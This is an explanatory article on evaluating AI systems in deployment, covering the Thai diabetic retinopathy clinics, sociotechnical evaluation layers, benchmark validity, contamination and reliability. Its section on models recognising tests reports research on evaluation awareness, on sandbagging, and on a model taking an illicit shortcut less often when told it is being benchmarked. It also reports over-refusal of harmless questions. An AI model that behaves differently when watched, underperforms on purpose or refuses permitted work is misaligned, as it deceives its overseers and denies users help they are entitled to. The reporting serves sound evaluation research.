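# Testing and verifying AI systems in use: dynamic and sociotechnical methods beyond capability benchmarks

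## Models, deployed systems and the people around them: what can be tested

Testing and verifying AI systems in use means finding out whether an AI product works, and is safe, in the conditions under which people use it. The field borrows from software engineering, safety engineering and the social sciences. Most AI testing is narrower and relies on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that measure what a model can do. A benchmark gives a score quickly and lets a buyer or researcher compare models on equal terms, but the score only covers the model's answers to those tasks. Wider methods have been developed to find out what happens once nurses, call centres or other software start to rely on a model's answers.

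### The Thai eye clinics

Google Health's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, used in Thai clinics, shows the gap. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and an answer could take ten weeks. Google's deep-learning system, a neural network that learns from example images, detected signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used it in eleven Thai clinics.

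The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse any image below a quality threshold, a reasonable precaution against wrong diagnoses. But the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose image was rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses who believed a rejected scan showed no disease lost time retaking or editing it. The software also had to upload every image to a remote server, which took 60 to 90 seconds according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning. The rejection rate may vary widely. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, gives a range of 8% to 39% in a Thai study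 of the technology.

The model read usable images about as well as its developers had hoped, but the service around it was slower and more burdensome than the laboratory figure had suggested. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites and found it 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4% of those cases, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who read the same images. The study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, so its figures leave out some of the practical trouble. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the accuracy study, argued that better detection does not improve anyone's health if the local health system has no specialist to treat the patients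 whom the software refers.

This case describes past practice. Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed its protocol during the research so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. By March 2026, the screening model had provided over one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia, according to Hassidim and Chou (2026) in *Google Research at The Check Up*. That number measures uptake but shows little about how the clinics now run.

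### The model, the AI system and the sociotechnical system

An airline might use a chat assistant to answer questions about refunds. The model is the trained network alone, which the airline probably rents from an AI company. The AI system is the model plus everything the airline has added to it: written instructions, a database of fare rules, a tool that can issue refunds, a filter for abusive language and the chat window. The sociotechnical system also includes the passengers, the staff who handle difficult conversations, the refund policy and the call centre managers' targets.

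Any of these can fail even when the component inside it works. The model may interpret fare rules perfectly, but the AI system may still quote last year's rules because nobody updated the database. The AI system may quote the right rule, but passengers may still not get their money because they give up at the third question or because staff have stopped checking the refusals.

Authors define "AI system" differently, so a report that a "system" has passed a test can mean different things. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a trained model, perhaps with filters, that is ready to go into a product. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), from the same group at Google DeepMind, extends the term to finished applications. Under the first definition, a test of the system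 would not cover the airline's database and refund tool.

Responsibility is split along similar lines. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, says in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) that a model's developer understands the model but rarely sees how resellers and end users use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. The usual engineering method for complicated products, testing each part and then how the parts fit together, works poorly here because both a model's behaviour and its effect on the software built on it are hard to predict.

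### What the terms mean

US government documents refer to the checking of AI as TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In NIST's scheme, evaluation is the umbrella term for any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation. It uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure a defined characteristic, such as the share of a fixed list of refund questions that the assistant answers correctly. Verification checks that a product meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use, so the evaluator has to know who will use it and for what. If the airline's specification contains the wrong refund deadline, an assistant that repeats it passes verification but fails validation.

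Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail. NIST warns that AI developers use the phrase inconsistently and in ways that conflict with its use in other fields. A field test puts the system in front of ordinary users in realistic conditions. *Reality Check*, a position paper on AI evaluation by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), pairs the two methods, using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to establish how widespread they are in regular use. NIST's ARIA programme combined both methods with tests of the model (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*).

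Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. NIST describes it as not generally achievable for large models, so evaluators mostly have to estimate probabilities from samples. Conventional code around the model is a more promising target. A developer might prove that the airline's refund routine never pays more than the ticket cost, whatever output the model sends it, but that proof would not establish that the money went to the right passenger.

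### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

NIST has evaluated thousands of AI systems since it began with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. Its page *SI measurement and evaluation*, which now calls AI "SI" (for "super intelligence"), reports that these evaluations have typically measured accuracy and robustness. The argument for studying more than the machine predates NIST's evaluations. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth coined "socio-technical" in a 1951 study of how mechanisation affected the work of British coal miners. They used the term for the changing ways in which workers and industrial technology affect each other.

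The theory that grew from this work holds that social and technical factors together produce good or bad performance, so improving one part alone, usually the technical one, tends to create unplanned interactions that damage the whole. Choong and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect problems with AI evaluations that focus on the computational side.

The Thai quality threshold fits the pattern fairly well. A stricter threshold protects the accuracy of the readings the software gives, but in a dim clinic it also means more rejected images, more journeys and more annoyed nurses. The team responded by changing who looked at the rejected images and left the network as it was. One case does not establish a tendency, though, and many technical improvements simply help. A faster upload, for example, would have made those mornings better for everybody. The theory is most useful as a reason to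 check the rest of the arrangement after improving one part.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues turned this outlook into a framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. They based the framework on safety engineering. Safety engineers once assessed a plant by listing how each component might fail and adding up the results. This method suited hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes, but it works poorly for software that people can use in ways nobody planned, because an accident may result from interactions between parts that each work as designed.

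The framework has three layers, each of which adds context. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical components, including its outputs, training data, filters and energy use. The human interaction layer covers what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and society. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) includes in this layer consequences that appear only at scale, such as political polarisation or a shift in public trust.

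Misinformation is the framework's worked example. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements, provided the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Whether a false statement misleads anyone depends on who reads it, in what application, and whether the application labels synthetic content clearly. Whether misleading many readers damages public knowledge depends on factors such as the habits of the press and whether fact-checking institutions exist. A low error rate is therefore good news, but the error rate alone, whether low or high, does not determine the size of the harm.

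The layers overlap. An adversarial tester who tries to extract dangerous instructions is measuring capability, but the same session also shows how much effort a malicious user would need, which belongs to the human interaction layer. People also shape the system itself, since the opinions of those who label its training data affect what it later does. Evaluators can work on all the layers at once rather than in sequence.

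Rauh and colleagues reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations of generative AI published between January 2018 and December 2023, and found that most examined the model's outputs in isolation. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. The search covered only publications in English. It is also three years old, so the review describes the field up to 2023 rather than its present balance.

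### First-, second- and third-order effects

Schwartz and colleagues classify effects by how far removed they are from the system's output. First-order effects concern the output itself, such as whether an answer is accurate or contains a stereotype. Second-order effects are longer-term results that may follow from using the system. Third-order effects are broader changes that may come from AI's role in society. For the airline, a wrong answer about a deadline is a first-order effect. Staff gradually losing the habit of checking refund rules is a second-order effect, and a change in the nature of call-centre work across the economy would be a third-order effect.

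They then match methods to effects. The settings in their scheme are computation alone (*in silico*), the laboratory (*in vitro*) and the place where people really use the system (*in situ*).

| Approach | Order of effects | Setting | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | First | Computation alone | How often does the system give the most accurate answer? |
| Testing and evaluation | First and second | All three | Are its text summaries of any value to users? |
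| Verification and validation | First and second | All three | Does it classify material as the vendor claims? |
| Programme evaluation | Second and third | Laboratory and place of use | Do AI assistants make people's work better? |

Programme evaluation (the last row) is the study of whether an intervention, such as giving a whole department an AI assistant, achieves what its sponsors wanted.

The table is mainly useful for matching the kind of evidence to the kind of question. A benchmark result, for example, cannot show that a department will become more productive. The table is less precise as a classification. It uses "evaluation" for only one row, whereas NIST uses the word for all of them. The distinction between second- and third-order effects is also not consistent. The paper's abstract counts workforce transformation as a second-order effect, but the table lists the question of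 how AI will change categories of employment over time under programme evaluation, which covers both orders. That question requires a forecast, and no trial of a single product could answer it.

Schwartz and colleagues argue that methods can support broader claims as they take in more context. They are right, but NIST observes that evaluators often cannot specify the relevant variables or hold them constant, and that methods from the social sciences usually give less precise results than tests of simpler targets.

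### Four choices that define a test

Layers and orders help to classify evaluations, but planning one requires more concrete decisions. Four of these fix a test's scope: what to test, over what period, in what setting and against which outcomes. The tests of the Thai screening tool had quite different scopes.

| | Laboratory accuracy test | Raumviboonsuk and colleagues | Beede and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
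| Object | The model | The AI system, with specialists re-reading every image | The AI system, nurses, patients and clinic routines |
| Period | A single measurement | December 2018 to March 2020 | Regular visits over eight months |
| Setting | Laboratory | Nine primary care sites | Eleven clinics |
| Outcome | Correct readings | Correct readings and referrals | Nurses' work, patients' experience, usable images |

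The middle column shows why "real-world testing" is too vague a description. That study was done in the clinic, but its main outcome was still accuracy. It could show that the software matched specialists, but could easily have missed how much time nurses spent on retakes.

Dynamic and sociotechnical methods extend a test in different ways. A dynamic test changes its content, participants or timing as the system or its surroundings change, so it mainly extends the period the test covers. For example, the airline might write new questions whenever its fare rules change and rerun them after every model update. A sociotechnical test examines people and organisations as well as the AI system and includes what happens to them among its outcomes, which usually requires a more realistic setting. A test can be one without being the other. A program that keeps generating new attacks on a model in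 isolation is dynamic but involves no users. Watching staff work with one fixed version of the assistant for an afternoon is sociotechnical but not dynamic, and the results go out of date with the next update.

NIST treats evaluation findings as time-bound, especially for AI, because the surroundings change and some systems keep learning after release. But the number of combinations of users, settings and versions grows much faster than any testing budget, and nobody can repeat eight months of clinic visits each time a developer adjusts the network. An engineer choosing between two versions of the eye-screening model would do better with a fixed set of images, which gives a quick answer that a colleague can check. A health ministry deciding whether to send the tool to busy, badly lit clinics needs someone to watch nurses use it in those conditions.

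## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Suppose the airline's refund assistant answers 97% of a fixed list of questions correctly, and the airline wants to let it settle refunds without staff checking them. The score is relevant to that decision only under several assumptions, any of which may be false. Educational testers have worked on the same problem for decades, because universities also have to make admissions decisions using English test scores.

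### From a score to a decision

For the psychometrician Michael Kane, validating a test means arguing for a particular interpretation and use of its scores, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Kane originally defined four inferences, which *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implication (the step to a decision).

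| Inference | What the airline has to assume | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | The marking scheme recognises right answers | Faulty answer keys, ambiguous questions |
| Generalisation: from these questions to similar ones | The list is a large, fair sample that the model has not seen | Contamination, small or lopsided samples |
| Extrapolation: from the test to real use | Passengers' messages make the same demands as the list | Shortcuts, missing context, unusual users |
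| Decision: from expected performance to action | The benefits outweigh the cost of the errors | Errors that are expensive or fall on one group |

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt the scheme to machine learning and write it as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. Evaluators state the inference they want, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of the assumptions to the spans of a bridge, which can't be crossed if even one span fails.

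Scoring fails quite often, even though it seems like the safest step. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks. They traced most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong to grading errors, incorrect reference solutions or badly specified questions. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. The physicists also excluded some flawed questions, so the scores before and after do not cover exactly the same questions. Scoring can also err in the model's favour. ImageNet, the photograph-sorting benchmark behind much of the progress in computer vision, accepted an answer if the right label was among five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would earn full marks for a picture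 of a miniature schnauzer.

Generalisation is mostly a matter of statistics. The test questions should be independent of the model, drawn at random from the population of interest, and numerous enough. If the airline's list has 100 questions and the model scores 97%, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 92% to 99%. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to 96% to 98%. Neither range is reliable if the list leaves out, say, group bookings.

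Extrapolation is harder, because a model can succeed on a test for reasons that disappear in use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes an X-ray model that identified collapsed lungs with high accuracy, but did so by detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the positive images showed these drains, and the model's performance dropped by more than 20% when researchers removed those images. The model was worst at finding patients who had not yet been treated, the ones a hospital would most want help finding.

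Even a perfect estimate of how a system performs in use is not enough to decide whether to deploy it. A wrongly refused refund and a wrongly paid one cost different people different amounts. If the 3% of answers that are wrong go mainly to passengers who write in a second language, the average will not show it. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore require a decision rule to reflect the real costs and benefits, treat subgroups fairly and avoid harmful systemic effects. A benchmark's list of questions does not contain the information needed to meet these requirements.

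### Measuring "helpful medical advice"

When a benchmark covers a broad concept, people may also disagree about what the score should measure. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured contested concepts such as democracy and ideology. The framework has four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements.

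"Helpful medical advice" shows how the levels work. The background concept is everything people might mean by the phrase. A doctor may think of accuracy, a patient of reassurance and an insurer of fewer unnecessary visits. Systematisation narrows this to an explicit definition. An evaluator might decide that advice to an adult with new symptoms is helpful if it recommends the right level of care, names the warning signs that should change the plan, and uses words the reader understands. Each of these becomes an indicator, which is an observable variable. The evaluator must also decide how the indicators combine. Here, giving zero to any answer with a dangerously wrong level of care is better than adding the indicators up, because clear prose does not compensate for telling someone with a heart attack to rest at home.

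Operationalisation then turns the definition into instruments. Doctors could judge the level of care and the warning signs, using written guidelines with examples. Lay readers could say what they would do after reading the answer, which tests comprehension better than asking whether it seemed clear. To apply the instruments, the evaluator has to choose a population of messages and sample from it. A result such as "82% helpful" means something different for tidy case descriptions from a medical exam than for messages from worried people.

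Wallach and colleagues then check the validity of the instruments and results in several ways. Content validity means that the definition includes everything important, such as advice for people with several illnesses. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of helpful advice, and discriminant validity means that it differs from measures of other things, such as the length of the answer. Predictive validity means that people who receive high-scoring advice get the right care, which is not guaranteed because a model's medical score can diverge from its users' results. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. For example, if the scoring penalizes missed emergencies but not needless hospital visits, developers will have a reason to build a system that sends everybody to hospital.

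The framework's main benefit is separating disagreements about the concept from disagreements about the instruments used to measure it. A nurse or patient can object that the definition ignores cost without reading any scoring code. But the framework cannot settle which definition is right, and applying it properly takes far more work than using an existing benchmark.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the convergent and discriminant checks on a large scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with technical problems or too little spread in scores, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with other reasoning benchmarks, so the two labels may not measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed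 only weakly. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One typical BBQ question asks which of two people is strong but gives too little information to decide, and a model can get it wrong through prejudice or bad reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in the announcement of a commercial model.

In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove the tests are bad, because a concept like bias may have several dimensions. A buyer who is told that a system has low bias should therefore ask which benchmark the claim is based on.

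### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Much of this criticism goes back to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which compared benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that claims to exhibit everything in the world. Any set of tasks is finite and somebody chose it, so it cannot stand for language understanding in general. Raji and colleagues accepted that benchmarks were useful for narrower purposes.

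Four years later, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark developers work. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing to 2,189. A language model then screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers selected 445 of these and coded each for its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

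Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their questions from whatever dataset was at hand. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other 84% have no direct way to tell whether a one-point lead is due to chance.

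These percentages are approximate. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers a second time, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. The sample also ends in 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. Still, 16% is so low that the true figure would be acceptable only if the coding errors were very large.

Bean and colleagues also show that a flawed benchmark can support a modest claim. They consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics. People are mistaken when they treat a high score as proof of logical reasoning in general.

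Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms of benchmarks into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and the gaming of results. One study they cite found that only four of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks supplied the scripts needed to replicate their results. Another compared clinicians' stated needs with the available medical benchmarks and found no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently. Eriksson and colleagues also object to one-time testing because it ignores how people and other software interact with a model.

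They started from well-cited critiques, followed the references, and kept only works mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. This method is better for listing problems than for estimating how common they are. Bean and colleagues provide better evidence on frequency.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination happens when test questions, or very similar ones, appear in a model's training data. The model may then repeat an answer it has seen. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones published later. They also cite an October 2024 study in which only nine of 30 models came with any report of overlap between training and test data.

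A benchmark can become contaminated without anyone cheating, because popular questions spread across the internet and model developers keep the techniques that raise a popular score. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark developers to hold some questions back and to insert a "canary string", a unique piece of text that reveals whether a training set includes the benchmark. Refreshed question sets and interactive benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 address the same problem by giving models new tasks.

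A benchmark can also saturate, which means the best models score so similarly that it no longer separates them. This happened with a classic test of handwritten digits, on which models now reach about 99.87%. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites a 2026 study that found close to half of widely used benchmarks were saturated.

Hu (2026) argues in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that crude scoring is often why a benchmark can no longer rank the top agents, though the usual response is to write harder questions. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI agents to repair real software, the score gaps between neighbouring agents in the top ten are smaller than the errors in the benchmark's tests. On a programming-contest benchmark, the top ten tie if the pass mark is the median human's result, although their contest scores differ. Partial credit would show those differences.

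Saturation may even be good news for the airline. If five models all answer 99% of refund questions correctly, and the questions are sound, the airline has learnt that any of them can handle the list. It then has to choose between them on other grounds, such as how consistently they succeed.

### Best performance and dependable performance

If a refund takes ten steps and the assistant gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole refund only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). To complete 97% of refunds, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

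In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this gap, using short questions that ordinary people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The final set has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question and estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

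The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When every try had to succeed, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models on single tries became large under this stricter requirement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when every try had to succeed, partly because it refused some harmless questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right. Misreading images accounted for about 73% of wrong answers.

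The results also test the refund calculation's assumption that errors are independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and right on all four tries of the same question 97.5% of the time. If errors were independent, the second figure would be about 91%, so repeats of one question tend to succeed or fail together. Errors on different questions are much closer to independent, even within a family. Among the top 12 models, the rate of complete success on a family was only two to eight points higher than independence would predict. The 0.74 is therefore a reasonable first guess for ten different steps but far too low for ten repetitions of one step. A real refund process may do better if a later step catches an earlier mistake.

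The airline cannot estimate its error rate from the exam, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. The exam therefore overrepresents questions that models find hard. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody measured whether the same person would succeed 16 times out of 16. The result is best read as a warning against relying on average scores, and it applies to any benchmark that reports one try per question.

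### When a model can recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to how an AI model behaves in real use if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The model might behave better because of the test, take more liberties because the consequences look unreal, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Good scoring and sampling do not correct for any of these changes.

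In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI sessions and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. They report the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, where guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the models were asked to make the distinction, the experiment doesn't show whether they make it unprompted.

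*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic research that found internal signs of test recognition in models on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported that internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

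*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its experiments extremely rarely wrote that they suspected a test, but it warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Studies disagree on whether awareness of being evaluated changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which stated awareness had little causal effect on the benchmark behaviour of openly available reasoning models, and another in which it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. An informal experiment on Anthropic's models found a larger effect in one of them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, then added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the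 shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A tester who saw only the 7% would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 takes the shortcut when it isn't told about the benchmark. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so the size of the drop may not carry over to others.

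The problem affects tests of honesty or restraint more than tests of ability. A model that solves a hard equation has shown that it can solve it, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Tests of honesty or restraint, however, are meant to predict how a model will behave when it detects no sign of being monitored.

### The case for benchmarks

Despite these failings, machine learning has depended on benchmarks since the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, tired of grand promises and began comparing systems on shared tasks with unseen test data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) takes the critics' objections seriously but still defends the practice, writing that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians recommended keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers published theirs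 and competed on it for years, which according to the textbooks should have ruined the results.

Part of the explanation is that models often keep their rank even when their scores change. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new photographs in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite several other studies with stable rankings, including one in which 16 models ranked almost identically on ImageNet and on other image classification tasks. An engineer who chose the top-ranked model would have chosen well but misjudged how accurate it would be.

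Language models are a harder case, because some developers train their models for the kind of task in a benchmark and others do not. Rankings can then differ substantially between two related tests. Researchers have found that the rankings agree much more closely when every model gets the same preparation before the test, and *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieves this for two mathematics benchmarks without a separate training set. The benchmark can then serve as a measure of what models could do with equal preparation. That is more useful to a developer who plans to train a model further than to the airline, which will use the model without further training.

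Benchmarks are quick, give comparable results, and cost little enough to run after every change. A developer who changes a model overnight can learn by morning whether it has become worse at arithmetic.

Some abilities have to be tested before release. It would be too dangerous to find out in the field whether a model helps members of the public make chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, and released Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards. That judgement drew on more than benchmarks, but it required controlled tests of capability.

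A model that completes a dangerous task under sound test conditions has the ability to do it. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the testers may have used poor prompts or too few attempts, or the model may have performed below its ability. A low score therefore supports a claim of safety only when the testers have made a serious effort to get the model's best performance.

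Koyejo sums up the dispute by distinguishing two uses of a benchmark, as a compass and as a certificate. Developers use it as a compass, to see whether they are moving in the right direction. Critics usually attack its use as a certificate that a system is ready. Misreading a score during development wastes some training time, but wrongly certifying a system harms people who had no say in the test. Regulators are in the hardest position because they often need evidence before release and cannot test a product privately first.

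Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, catching regressions and finding abilities that should delay or restrict a release. An airline, for example, can reasonably use them to cut twenty candidate models to three. Before the airline lets one of the three refuse refunds on its own, though, it needs evidence of how that model works with the airline's own rules, its software and the messages its passengers send.

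## Deciding what to test: from uses and hazards to requirements

The airline can verify its refund assistant against its refund rules. If passengers have 30 days to claim, a tester can submit one claim on day 29 and another on day 31 and check whether the assistant treats them differently. The company that trained the underlying model has no equivalent rules covering everything its customers use it for, such as writing code, planning lessons and summarising medical notes. "Be helpful" is a reasonable aim, but it is too vague to verify as written.

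AI developers see this as a reason for separate guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, argues in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that advanced general-purpose AI raises its own testing problems. Such guidance might help developers, but a hospital that buys their model would still need requirements for its own use.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found "use of the demo" too vague to show which hazards anyone could control, because people can use an image generator for almost anything. They narrowed the analysis to making and sharing one kind of output, such as a storyboard for a video. In that setting, somebody writes the prompt, somebody sets the safety filter and somebody decides whether to publish, and each decision can have a requirement attached.

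An organisation can look for requirements by describing how people will use the system, by working backwards from possible harm, or by starting from its own goals. These methods produce different enough results that a careful buyer would try more than one method.

### Scenarios from people who do the work

Choong and colleagues, at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, start with how a system will be used. They want evaluations to be comparable, and comparing two test results reveals little if the testers had different users and tasks in mind. Their procedure turns a rough description of a use into a written scenario that another team could work from.

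It begins with a six-part worksheet covering the use case, sector, users, intended outcomes, expected impacts and performance measures. Users can be direct, such as a loan officer who works with the software, or indirect, such as the loan applicant. Impacts include costs and risks as well as benefits.

The researchers piloted the worksheet with experts in healthcare, content moderation and intelligence analysis. They then used it in discussions with 17 experts from US financial services, including some from the country's largest institutions. Each meeting included two to four colleagues from the same organisation, so the researchers could hear several views of its work. The discussions produced six use cases: cyber defence, software developer productivity, gathering evidence on financial crime, filing suspicious activity reports, writing credit memos and supporting call centre staff.

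Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then expanded the six use cases in three stages:

1. The model wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each scenario.
2. It added the direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics. The researchers used NIST's list of generative AI risks to keep the coverage consistent.
3. It wrote a narrative of someone using the system and an objective for the evaluators, who in this case would be red teamers.

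Researchers reviewed the output after every stage and adjusted the prompts before starting the next one, so that the model would not build a detailed story on an unrealistic premise. They produced 107 scenarios.

One of the scenarios under call centre support is "Transaction dispute resolution", in which AI helps staff settle disputed payments. The published list gives only its title and description. A bank could fill in the rest like this:

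| Stage | Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Worksheet | Use case and sector | Internal call centre support in financial services |
| 1 | Title and description | Transaction dispute resolution: AI helps staff settle disputed payments |
| 2 | Users | Call centre staff (direct); customers and merchants (indirect) |
| 2 | Intended outcome and benefit | Staff settle valid claims correctly in one call |
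| 2 | Risk | The assistant quotes an old deadline and the bank turns away a valid claim |
| 2 | Metric | Share of valid claims that staff reject |
| 3 | Narrative | A customer reports a payment she did not make. The bank extended its deadline last week, and the employee has three minutes to answer |
| 3 | Evaluation objective | Find dates and phrasings that produce a wrong deadline, and record whether the employee notices |

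The bank now has something to test but still needs to set a requirement. For example, it could require that the assistant use the new deadline from the moment the rule takes effect, and that staff wrongly reject no more than one valid claim in 1,000. Choong and colleagues leave how to turn scenarios into working measures for later research.

The scenarios also depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. All the uses the experts described were internal, perhaps because they were reluctant to discuss customer-facing ones. Several said their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers, which suggests that the customer-facing uses they left out may be the ones that most need testing. The experts also favoured uses with large expected productivity gains, and they mostly spoke for large organisations. The worksheet lists customers as indirect users, but the experts had to guess what mattered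 to them.

Using a language model to write the scenarios saves a lot of work, but reviewers will find it harder to notice a scenario the model never proposed than to strike out an unrealistic one. Choong and colleagues have written a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready for use, including questions about missing perspectives, but have not yet formally tested it with experts.

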